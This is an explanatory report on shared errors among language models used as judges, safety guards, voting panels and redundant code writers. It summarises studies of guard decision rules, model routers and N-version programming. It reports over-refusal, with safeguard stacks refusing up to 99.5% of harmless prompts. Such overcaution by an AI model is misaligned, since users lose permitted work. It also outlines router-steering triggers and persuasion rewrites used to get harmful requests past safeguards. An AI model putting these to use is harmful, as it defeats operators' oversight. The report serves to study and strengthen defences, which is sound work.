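Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how much the models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how much two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA is 0 when the models agree as much as independent models would, positive when they agree more, and negative when they agree less. It cannot exceed 1.

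A language model gives each option a probability, and CAPA uses these instead of only the final choice. This matters when two models are both nearly undecided, since a difference of 49% to 51% can otherwise look like complete disagreement. If $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o$, observed agreement is

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o),$$

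where $D$ is the set of questions and $O(x)$ the options for question $x$. This is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each picked according to its own probabilities. Expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

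Here are two invented pairs of models answering questions with four options, each model giving its chosen option a probability of 1.

| Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 65.3% | 0.28 |
| 95% | 92% | 90.3% | 0.17 |

The more accurate pair agrees more often, but most of that agreement comes from both being right, and its CAPA is lower.

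CAPA counts agreement on both right and wrong answers, while Tieman and Markou count only identical wrong answers, as a share of the questions that at least one model gets wrong. CAPA also assumes that an independent model's errors fall at random across the questions, so two models that merely tend to get the same hard questions wrong will score above 0.

### Judges favour models like themselves

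Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether a model judges similar models leniently. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam-style benchmark, once with the options and once in free text. Nine models then judged the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The researchers used the multiple-choice results to calculate CAPA for each pair of models and the answering model's true accuracy.

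All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model scored 51%.

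Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. A wrong answer therefore counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

A reviewing model from another company avoids the extra leniency towards its own family, but it will still tend to approve faults it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues could not show that similarity causes the leniency, because that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. The effect was larger in small judges, and the stronger judges' marks depended more on accuracy, so a current model may be less biased than the ones they tested.

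Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and used CAPA to measure each model's similarity to models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups, particularly among models trained to follow instructions. Changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent this increase. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which is some evidence against the objection that models share errors merely because some questions are hard.

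### Results from newer models

The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, but later studies confirm that models from different companies still make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The panel included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

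The average correlation between two members' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation. Nine judges at 0.39 amount to about 2.2 independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of extra judges could raise the total above about 2.6.

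The correct answer in Kohli's study was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so an error means disagreeing with the majority. In just over half of the cases that all nine models got wrong, the models labeled something a contradiction where most people saw none. This shared tendency in interpretation is a problem for a panel meant to apply human standards, but it is different from not knowing a fact.

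Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' errors were only slightly less correlated across families than within them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found a somewhat larger difference among 15 models with downloadable weights. They had pairs of models judge whether claims were true or false, and used a simple classifier called a probe to read each verdict from the model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

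| Test | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Gorbett and colleagues' task resembles a guard's, since each model either accepts or rejects. The formula for the joint miss rate, with the covariance written in terms of a correlation, gives the rate at which both models accept the same false claim:

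$$p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' rates of accepting false claims and $\rho$ is the correlation between those errors. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and improving each model's error rate to 17.5% would do about as much.

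In the actual data, mixing families helped even less. With one kind of probe, same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims and mixed pairs 8.9%. With the other kind, same-family pairs accepted 8.4% and mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9%. Joint acceptance rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator would gain far more from measuring particular pairs than from choosing two different families.

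Such measurements usually require knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them, by giving the models opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, since one of the claims is false. But if both models get the comparison backwards, their answers are consistent and the check doesn't detect the error.

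It is less certain that errors are still growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that agreement beyond chance rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. But the newer models were more often large commercial ones. Agreement with human readers also rose by a similar factor, so the models may be converging partly on the answers people would give.

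Faulty answer keys can also make models seem to share more of their mistakes as they improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions and a model gives the true answer to all of those. These questions make up 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but 60% of the apparent errors of one that scores 95%. Two models that score 95% would then seem to share most of their mistakes, even though both answered those questions correctly. This happens in image recognition, where *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 31% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors, depending on the test, were on images with a wrong or questionable label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in MMLU-Pro's answer key had passed into later benchmarks. Nobody has shown how much of Goel and colleagues' trend is explained by faulty answer keys.

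### From exam questions to safety failures

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. It is enough to show that models from different companies are not necessarily independent, but the exam format overstates how much they share faults in some ways and understates it in others.

Some models favour a particular answer letter, which can make faults look more widely shared than they are. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" to 81% of questions. Two models with that habit would often give the same wrong answer without sharing any false belief, and Kim and colleagues' random rates of 13% and 33% do not allow for this. Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern followed the letter of the correct answer.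 When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions, only a marginal pattern remained, and it came mainly from a few models, including pairs of near-duplicates.

The multiple-choice format can also hide joint failure, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess correctly. If 15 models each guess independently among four options, the chance that all of them are wrong is about 1%. Chen gave models graduate-level science questions in free-text form, which leaves far less room for lucky guesses. Every model failed on the same 12.7% of the questions, a rate of joint failure that the multiple-choice version had hidden.

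Reading shared failures one by one helps separate real ones from faults in the test. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions on which a panel of four models agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. In two cases the answer was right, but the grader had rejected how it was written. In another, all four models gave a chemical energy per mole when the answer key had it per gram. Every real failure came from a convention or assumption that all four models shared. Guards could similarly share an assumption about what harmful requests look like, but exam questions can't show whether they do.

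Outside exams, there is evidence of shared error in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions. The choice of questions affects the correlation because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction.

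Similar wording is weaker evidence that models share faults. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that more than 70 models gave very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, and left open whether the effect is real. Even if it is, models that write similar metaphors may still miss different harmful requests.

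Safety decisions may vary more between companies than factual knowledge does, because they depend heavily on safety training, which each company does for itself. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal patterns were more stable within a model family, even over several generations and sizes, than across families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, the models almost never produced unsafe text on a test about hateful language, but kept refusing 6% to 9% of harmless requests. This is some reason to hope that guards from different families have different weaknesses, but these overall rates don't show whether two guards miss the same requests.

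## The case that mixing moves failures instead of removing them

If guards from different families have different weaknesses, they will sometimes disagree about a request, and the rule for combining their decisions determines which errors remain. A rule that stops more harmful requests usually stops more harmless ones too. This trade-off is the main reason to think that mixing models moves failures instead of removing them.

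### What each decision rule does to errors

Suppose three guard models each miss 10% of harmful requests and refuse 5% of harmless ones. The 5% is realistic, since *PGuard* (2026) presents guard models that blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary harmless text queries on average, and 6% to 15% on tests of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

Assume first that the guards' errors are independent. Under "any can block", the system misses only 0.1% of harmful requests, as calculated earlier, but it refuses 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of harmless ones, because each must get past all three guards. Under majority vote, two guards must agree to block, so the system misses 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of harmful requests and refuses 0.7% of harmless ones. If all three must agree to block, misses rise to 27.1% and false refusals fall to about 0.01%.

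Majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single guard here, so mixing can remove failures as well as move them. But that gain depends on the guards' errors being independent. In the earlier example, where the same tenth of harmful requests was hard for every guard, each guard missed 82% of the hard requests and 2% of the rest. Harmless requests can have a hard tenth too, such as worried parents' questions about household poisons. Suppose each guard refuses 41% of those and 1% of the rest, which again averages 5%.

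| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, shared hard cases | False refusals, independent | False refusals, shared hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Any can block | 0.1% | 5.5% | 14.3% | 10.6% |
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| All must agree to block | 27.1% | 15.2% | 0.01% | 0.7% |

With shared hard cases, majority vote misses 9.3% of harmful requests, hardly better than one guard. If each guard misses a particular case with probability $p$, the majority misses it with probability

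$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3,$$

which is smaller than $p$ only when $p$ is below one half. On the easy cases, voting cuts misses from 2% to 0.1%. On the hard ones it raises them from 82% to 91%, because most of the guards are usually wrong.

"Any can block" still cuts misses to 5.5%, but it produces twice as many false refusals as a single guard. Overlap between guards makes this rule miss more harmful requests but refuse fewer harmless ones, since guards that refuse the same harmless requests add few new refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a guard unlike the others adds more false refusals, because it refuses harmless requests that the rest would have let through.

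### Measured false refusals

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) measured how errors change as a jury of models grows. Six models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta judged 492 database queries that the same six models had written. A jury accepted a query only if every member called it correct.

Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best single judge accepted correct queries at a rate just under 40 percentage points higher than wrong ones. The best pairs and trios widened that gap slightly. Juries of four or five accepted few wrong queries, but they also rejected more correct ones. The larger juries were therefore safer mostly because they were stricter, with little improvement in telling correct queries from wrong ones.

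Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a much larger downside in a system of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. Any one safeguard could block a request. They attacked the system with prompts that a search program had optimised against it, and separately tested it on two sets of harmless prompts.

| System | Successful attacks | Refused, 100 harmless prompts | Refused, 400 other harmless prompts |
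|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% | 35% |
| Six safeguards without the guard | 57% | 82% | not tested |
| All seven | 2% | 83% | 99.5% |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against attacks. Adding the other six models made no measurable difference to that protection, but it tripled or nearly tripled false refusals on both sets. On the larger set, the full system answered only 2 of 400 harmless prompts.

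Based on the safeguards' separate results, the full system was expected to refuse 60 prompts in the smaller set. It refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change what the main model does, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone. One adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse, and the other takes a vote over slightly garbled copies of the prompt.

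These rates are much higher than an operator would see on ordinary traffic, because both sets consist of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Only one of the seven safeguards was a separate language model, so the experiment provides little evidence about panels of guards from different companies, but it is a clear case in which adding up the individual safeguards' refusals gave the wrong total.

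An operator who wants to reduce refusals also has to find out which part of the system produces them. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined systems with a guard in front of a main model. When the guard read attacks in their original encoded form, it accounted for only 41% to 45% of the refusals. The main model refused the rest by itself, but a test that counts only total refusals attributes all of them to the guard.

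### Strict and permissive members

Companies set very different policies on what their models should refuse. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reports that 21 models with downloadable weights refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless prompts. The models that refused more of these prompts were no safer, with a correlation of about −0.03 between false refusals and unsafe answers.

Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. A small DeepSeek model refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful ones. A system that refuses whenever either model refuses will turn away at least 11.1% of harmless prompts. If users can instead choose between the models, they will rarely have a harmless prompt refused, but they can get unsafe answers to at least 29.7% of harmful prompts, however careful the Llama model is. Qwen-2.5-7B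 refused only 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones, so an operator might do better to replace both models with it than to combine them.

Some services automate the search for a model that will answer. OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, lets customers list several in order of preference. According to its *Model Fallbacks* documentation, when moderation flags a request to the first model, OpenRouter by default sends it to the next, as it does during an outage. One example there uses MythoMax-L2-13B, a small model with downloadable weights, as the fallback for Claude Sonnet. Falling back helps when the first refusal was a mistake, as it was when Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack. But it also means the system refuses only what the most permissive model on the list refuses.

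Anthropic offers a more restricted version for its own models. Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable public models, has safety classifiers that can stop a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that customers can then have another Claude model try the request, but only one that Anthropic permits as a substitute. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the substitute is less capable, so it should be able to do less damage if it answers. Anthropic allows no substitute for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning.

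### Routers that choose the wrong model

A strong model offers no protection against dangerous requests that the router sends to another model. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B, a cheaper and weaker model. Mistral complied with every harmful test prompt. GPT-4o refused all of them in their plain form but complied with 60% when the attacker rewrote them using persuasion techniques.

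Two of the three open-source routers sent only 4% and 8% of the harmful prompts to GPT-4o. The third sent 48%, about the same as a coin toss. At the 4% rate, about 96% of plain harmful prompts would succeed, compared with half under a coin toss and none with GPT-4o alone. Two commercial Amazon routers, which chose between other models, sent 10% and 69% to the stronger model.

The open-source routers had learned from people's preferences between answers, and they seemed to choose a model by subject. They sent almost all programming questions to GPT-4o, even very easy ones. A harmful request that reads like a simple writing task would therefore tend to go to the weaker model, although nobody designed the routers to do that.

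Attackers can also steer a router. *RerouteGuard* (2026) describes attacks that put a trigger in front of a harmful request so that the router picks a cheaper, less secure model. Other triggers send simple requests to an expensive model to raise the operator's costs.

Routers built for safety do better, but only slightly when requests are unfamiliar. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) tested one on 393 harmful requests, with pools of up to 44 models. They left whole categories of request out of training and then tested the router on them. In 82% to 91% of the comparisons, it sent every new request to the same model, the one that had produced the least harm in training. It reduced harm slightly on average, but the median gain over always using that model was zero.

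Bhatti and Vaddina also found that the model with the fewest harmful answers refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If a router's designer measures only harm, the router may favour such models, and the extra refusals will not show up in the results.

### Faults in the combining component

Some systems merge several models' probabilities for each next token to write a single text. This is harder than counting votes because developers divide text into tokens differently, so the system first has to match one model's tokens to another's. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested several matching methods in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*. When they paired the tokens closest in spelling, adding a third model to the best two lowered the average score on six tests from 61.6 to 59.1.

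On one of these tests, a set of trivia questions, the three models scored 72.1, 63.2 and 63.1. Combined, they scored 59.6, lower than any of them alone. A different matching method scored 73.0 with the same models, so the loss came from the way the system combined them. Zeng and colleagues' own correction, which gives less weight to tokens on which the models sharply disagree, raised the combined score from 59.6 to about 73. The models were small and the tests measured general ability, but a safety system that merged probabilities in this way could have the same fault.

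A voting system needs a rule for members that crash or respond too late. If it counts a missing vote as "safe", an outage removes a safety check without anyone noticing, but if it counts one as "block", the outage stops the service. Anthropic's fallback takes the cautious approach of letting the original refusal stand when the substitute model is overloaded, so heavy traffic can produce false refusals.

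Every extra member also adds delay and cost. The delays add up when guards run one after another, and the user waits for the slowest guard when they run in parallel. If three guards are each independently slow on 1% of requests, the system is slow on about 3%. Under "any can block", the system can stop checking once one guard blocks a request, but this saves nothing on harmless requests, which are usually most of the traffic and have to pass every guard. With Anthropic's fallback, the wait for the first word can include the declined attempt, and for some types of request the customer pays for both attempts.

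### When more false refusals are worth it

A designer may reasonably trade one kind of failure for another if the first is far worse. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million requests, a single guard misses 100 harmful ones and refuses about 50,000 harmless ones. Three independent guards under the "any can block" rule miss 1 and refuse about 142,000. That is about 930 more false refusals for each additional harmful request caught, or about 1,250 with the shared hard cases in the table. The trade is worth making if a miss could help someone make a biological weapon, but not if it would only let through an insult.

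Anthropic made this choice for biology when it released Fable 5. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It sends flagged requests to a less capable model, so a legitimate user usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

Users can still get much worse results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on a graduate-level science test, but 55.6% if refusals counted as failures. On a test of longer tasks, it passed 22.8% of those it handled itself. When its safeguards diverted the work to Claude Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%, although those tasks may have been harder.

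Designers can reduce this problem by treating known users differently. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a programme that gives verified life-science organisations access to the company's most capable models. Telling users when a safeguard has acted also helps. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic apologised for hiding some of Fable 5's safeguards and made them visible, while warning that users might see more false positives as it refined its classifiers. If refusals drive users to a more permissive service, the operator loses them without preventing the harm.

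### Sending disagreements to a person

Human review seems to avoid the trade-off, but it requires a lot of labor. If three independent guards send their disagreements to a reviewer who never makes mistakes, errors remain only when all three guards are wrong together. Misses fall to 0.1% and false refusals to 0.01%, the lowest figure in each of the table's independent columns. But the guards would disagree on about 14% of requests. At a million requests a day and one minute per review, reviewing those disagreements would take almost 2,400 hours a day, or about 300 full-time reviewers.

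Real models may disagree more often than this on difficult material. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a safety test for models that handle sound and images, five models from different developers judged whether responses were harmful. All five agreed on 65.8% of responses, and they split four to one on another 22.6%. A person would have to review about a third of the responses to settle every disagreement, or about 12% to settle only the three-to-two splits. On a sample of 500, the majority vote matched the human consensus 92% of the time. The human annotators sometimes disagreed, so human review does not always give a clear answer.

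If nobody is responsible for settling disagreements, a detected fault may go uncorrected, as can happen with GitHub's rubber duck. A majority vote always produces a decision, but it can discard a correct warning from the only model that detected the problem. Operators who record outvoted warnings can at least check later how often those warnings were right.

Reviewers who see only the requests on which the guards disagree never see the ones that every guard misses. With the shared hard cases, 5.5% of harmful requests pass all three guards and so never reach a reviewer. People may make this worse by trusting the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output, which leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. The strength of the effect varies with the task and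 with who is accountable. Agreement among three guards may well seem more convincing than one guard's output, even when all three share the same weakness.

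## Redundant programs: an old experiment repeated with AI coders

Shared weaknesses among checkers are hard to measure when people disagree about what is harmful, or when a test's answer key contains mistakes. This is much less of a problem with computer programs, because a researcher can run many of them on the same million inputs, compare each result with a trusted reference program's, and count how often two or more are wrong on the same input.

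### The 1986 experiment

In N-version programming, N teams separately write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority output. By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in safety systems. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red if two programs disagreed. Supporters of the method expected teams working apart to make different mistakes. Some argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists.

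Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind this in 1986. They gave students at two American universities the specification for a small anti-missile program. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each student worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference program's, so a program was unlikely to be right by luck.

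If the programs failed independently, the expected number of inputs on which two or more fail would be

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times (1 - P_0 - P_1),$$

where $P_0$ is the chance that no program fails on an input and $P_1$ the chance that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' separate failure rates. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) puts the result at 127. The actual number was 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Yet the programs were individually good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

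Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared faults, since every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. Others handled only one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. One program with that fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

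Different mistakes could also produce joint failures. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently unrelated errors that caused correlated failures, because some inputs are difficult for several parts of the program. An engineer who finds different faults in two programs therefore can't conclude that the programs will fail at different times.

Critics at UCLA, where much of the early work on N-version programming took place, argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had tested this. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by methods close to the critics' own, in which the results were again inconsistent with independent failures.

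Majority voting still improved reliability in the 1986 experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from its data that an average group of three programs under majority vote failed about 19 times less often than an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed more than 600 times less often.

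### The same task for AI coders

Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), tools that let a language model write, run and correct code. The agents used 23 models in total, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. The table compares these 48 programs with the students' programs. Failures are per million inputs, and a triple fails when at least two of its three programs do.

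| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs with two or more failures, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs with two or more failures, observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, voting triple | 37 | 131 |
| Average failures, voting triple if independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

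The AI programs were better individually, but the triples made from them were worse because one fault was so common. In the 1986 experiment, no fault appeared in more than four of the 27 programs, according to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995). Ron and colleagues' published counts imply that 18 of the 48 AI programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others.

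The fault occurs in two of the 15 conditions, 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that covers them. When the points are nearly in a line, the circle through them is much larger than the one needed to cover them.

Using different agents or languages did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent, 55% of pairs from different agents, and 55% of pairs in different languages.

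The AI programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, while the students' programs did so about ten times as often. The lower ratio doesn't mean that AI coders are closer to independence, because the worst AI program failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, the expected number drops to about 31 but the observed number stays at 429, about 14 times as many.

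### What voting added

Ron and colleagues consider the experiment strong evidence that N-version programming with AI agents is useful. Their main figures are the fall in average failures from 387 to 131 and the 11,844 of 17,296 possible triples that never failed. Both figures depend heavily on the quality of the individual programs.

A triple with at least two flawless members can't fail, because those two always form a correct majority. With 27 flawless programs and 21 faulty ones, the number of such triples is

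$$\binom{27}{3} + \binom{27}{2}\times 21 = 2{,}925 + 7{,}371 = 10{,}296.$$

Only 7,000 triples had two or three faulty members, and 1,548 of these (22%) never failed. In those triples, voting worked as its inventors hoped, because the programs failed on different inputs and the other two outvoted whichever one was wrong. A triple picked at random had a 68% chance of never failing, compared with 56% for a single program.

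Much of the fall in average failures is due to the worst program, which produced more than half of all the failures in the experiment. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures, not far above the triples' average of 131. Voting removed the failures unique to one program, but not the 419 that 18 programs shared. Each of the 5,406 triples with at least two of those 18 programs failed 419 times.

An operator who used only the best program, or only programs from Codex, would have had no failures, since all 11 of Codex's admitted programs were flawless. A mixture of agents picked at random was therefore less reliable than three programs from Codex alone. But it is hard to know in advance which program is best. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and a 95% chance of exposing it requires about 7,100 tests. Running that many is easy with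 a trusted reference program, but an engineer who has one may not need the other programs.

Comparing programs is still useful without a reference. Only 154 of the 1,128 possible pairs of AI programs ever failed on the same input. A pair that stops whenever its members disagree, like the Gothenburg signals, would let through at most 57 failures per million inputs on average, fewer than half as many as a voting triple. It would also stop about 660 times per million inputs, which is worth accepting in a system that can stop safely, such as a guard that can refuse a request or refer it to a person.

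Engineers can make the same comparison before a system goes into use and investigate each disagreement, though this can't find a fault that every version shares. Bishop reports that the method found 31 of 33 known faults in three versions of a nuclear reactor protection program.

It is unclear whether voting will become more or less valuable as AI coders improve. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions could be a better investment than one excellent one, and that the advantage would grow as programs became more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues checked this against two sets of data. When they removed the worst programs from the 1986 experiment one at a time, the advantage of using three programs first shrank from 19-fold to 7-fold, then grew, at one point to 92-fold. In NASA's data, the advantage tended to be smallest under conditions where the programs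 were most reliable.

### How much of the possible gain mixing achieves

Results from the anti-missile program may overstate the dependence between versions. Bishop points out that many of the program's conditions hold if at least one set of points meets a test. A mistake about one set therefore has no effect when another set meets the test, and this hides mistakes on the same inputs in every version.

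Suppose two programs each make mistakes on 1% of inputs, independently of each other, but the mistakes show only on the same tenth of inputs and are masked on the rest. Each program visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. Both fail together on 0.001%, ten times the 0.0001% expected if their visible failures were independent. Bishop calculates that masking can make joint failures in the anti-missile program ten or even a hundred times more frequent than expected under independence.

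A test with many different problems is therefore valuable. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing about 200,000 programs. They discarded the 41% that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem. They then formed groups of three and five programs and had each group vote on every test.

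Their main measure is the share of the gain available under independence that voting actually achieves. A program or a group scores 1 if it passes every test for a problem and 0 if it fails any. The measure is

$$\frac{\sum(\text{group's score} - \text{average score of its members})}{\sum(\text{score expected under independence} - \text{average score of its members})},$$

where each sum runs over many groups. To find the expected score, Nogueira and colleagues take the share of tests that each member passes, work out the chance that a majority would pass one test if the members failed independently, and multiply that chance across all the tests.

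For example, three programs that each fail 3 of 30 tests all score 0 alone. If they fail independently, a majority passes any one test with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, and passes all 30 with probability 0.972³⁰, or about 0.43. In 100 such groups, voting should produce about 43 perfect scores. If it produces 18, it has achieved about 0.42 of the gain expected from independent failures.

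Across all groups of three, the actual figure was 0.43, and the table shows how it depended on what the members had in common. Nogueira and colleagues counted a group as mixed if it included at least two different models, languages or prompts, so some mixed groups contained two programs from one model.

| | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
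|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made by far the largest difference, and all twelve models achieved a larger share of the possible gain when combined with other models than with more copies of themselves. Asking one model to solve the problem in a different style brought almost no gain, which matters to anyone planning to build a panel by giving one model several sets of instructions.

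The gain from grouping programs was small, because most programs that passed the basic tests were already right. The average score was 0.88 for a single program, 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Groups from a single model scored higher than mixed ones, at 0.92 and 0.94, because the strongest models passed the basic tests more often and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The best pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, scored 0.97, slightly below GPT-OSS alone at 0.98.

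The measure treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, so some of the missing gain must come from tests that many programs would fail, whoever wrote them. But when Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs, they also found recurring faults. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs made the same underlying mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on its layout. In another, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs.

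### When every member reads the same specification

Programs in a voting system can also fail together because of flaws in the specification they all follow. Nogueira and colleagues, among other later writers, attribute the joint failures of 1986 partly to an ambiguous specification. Knight and Leveson, however, had judged that none of the common faults came from ambiguity. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier project exposed flaws in it.

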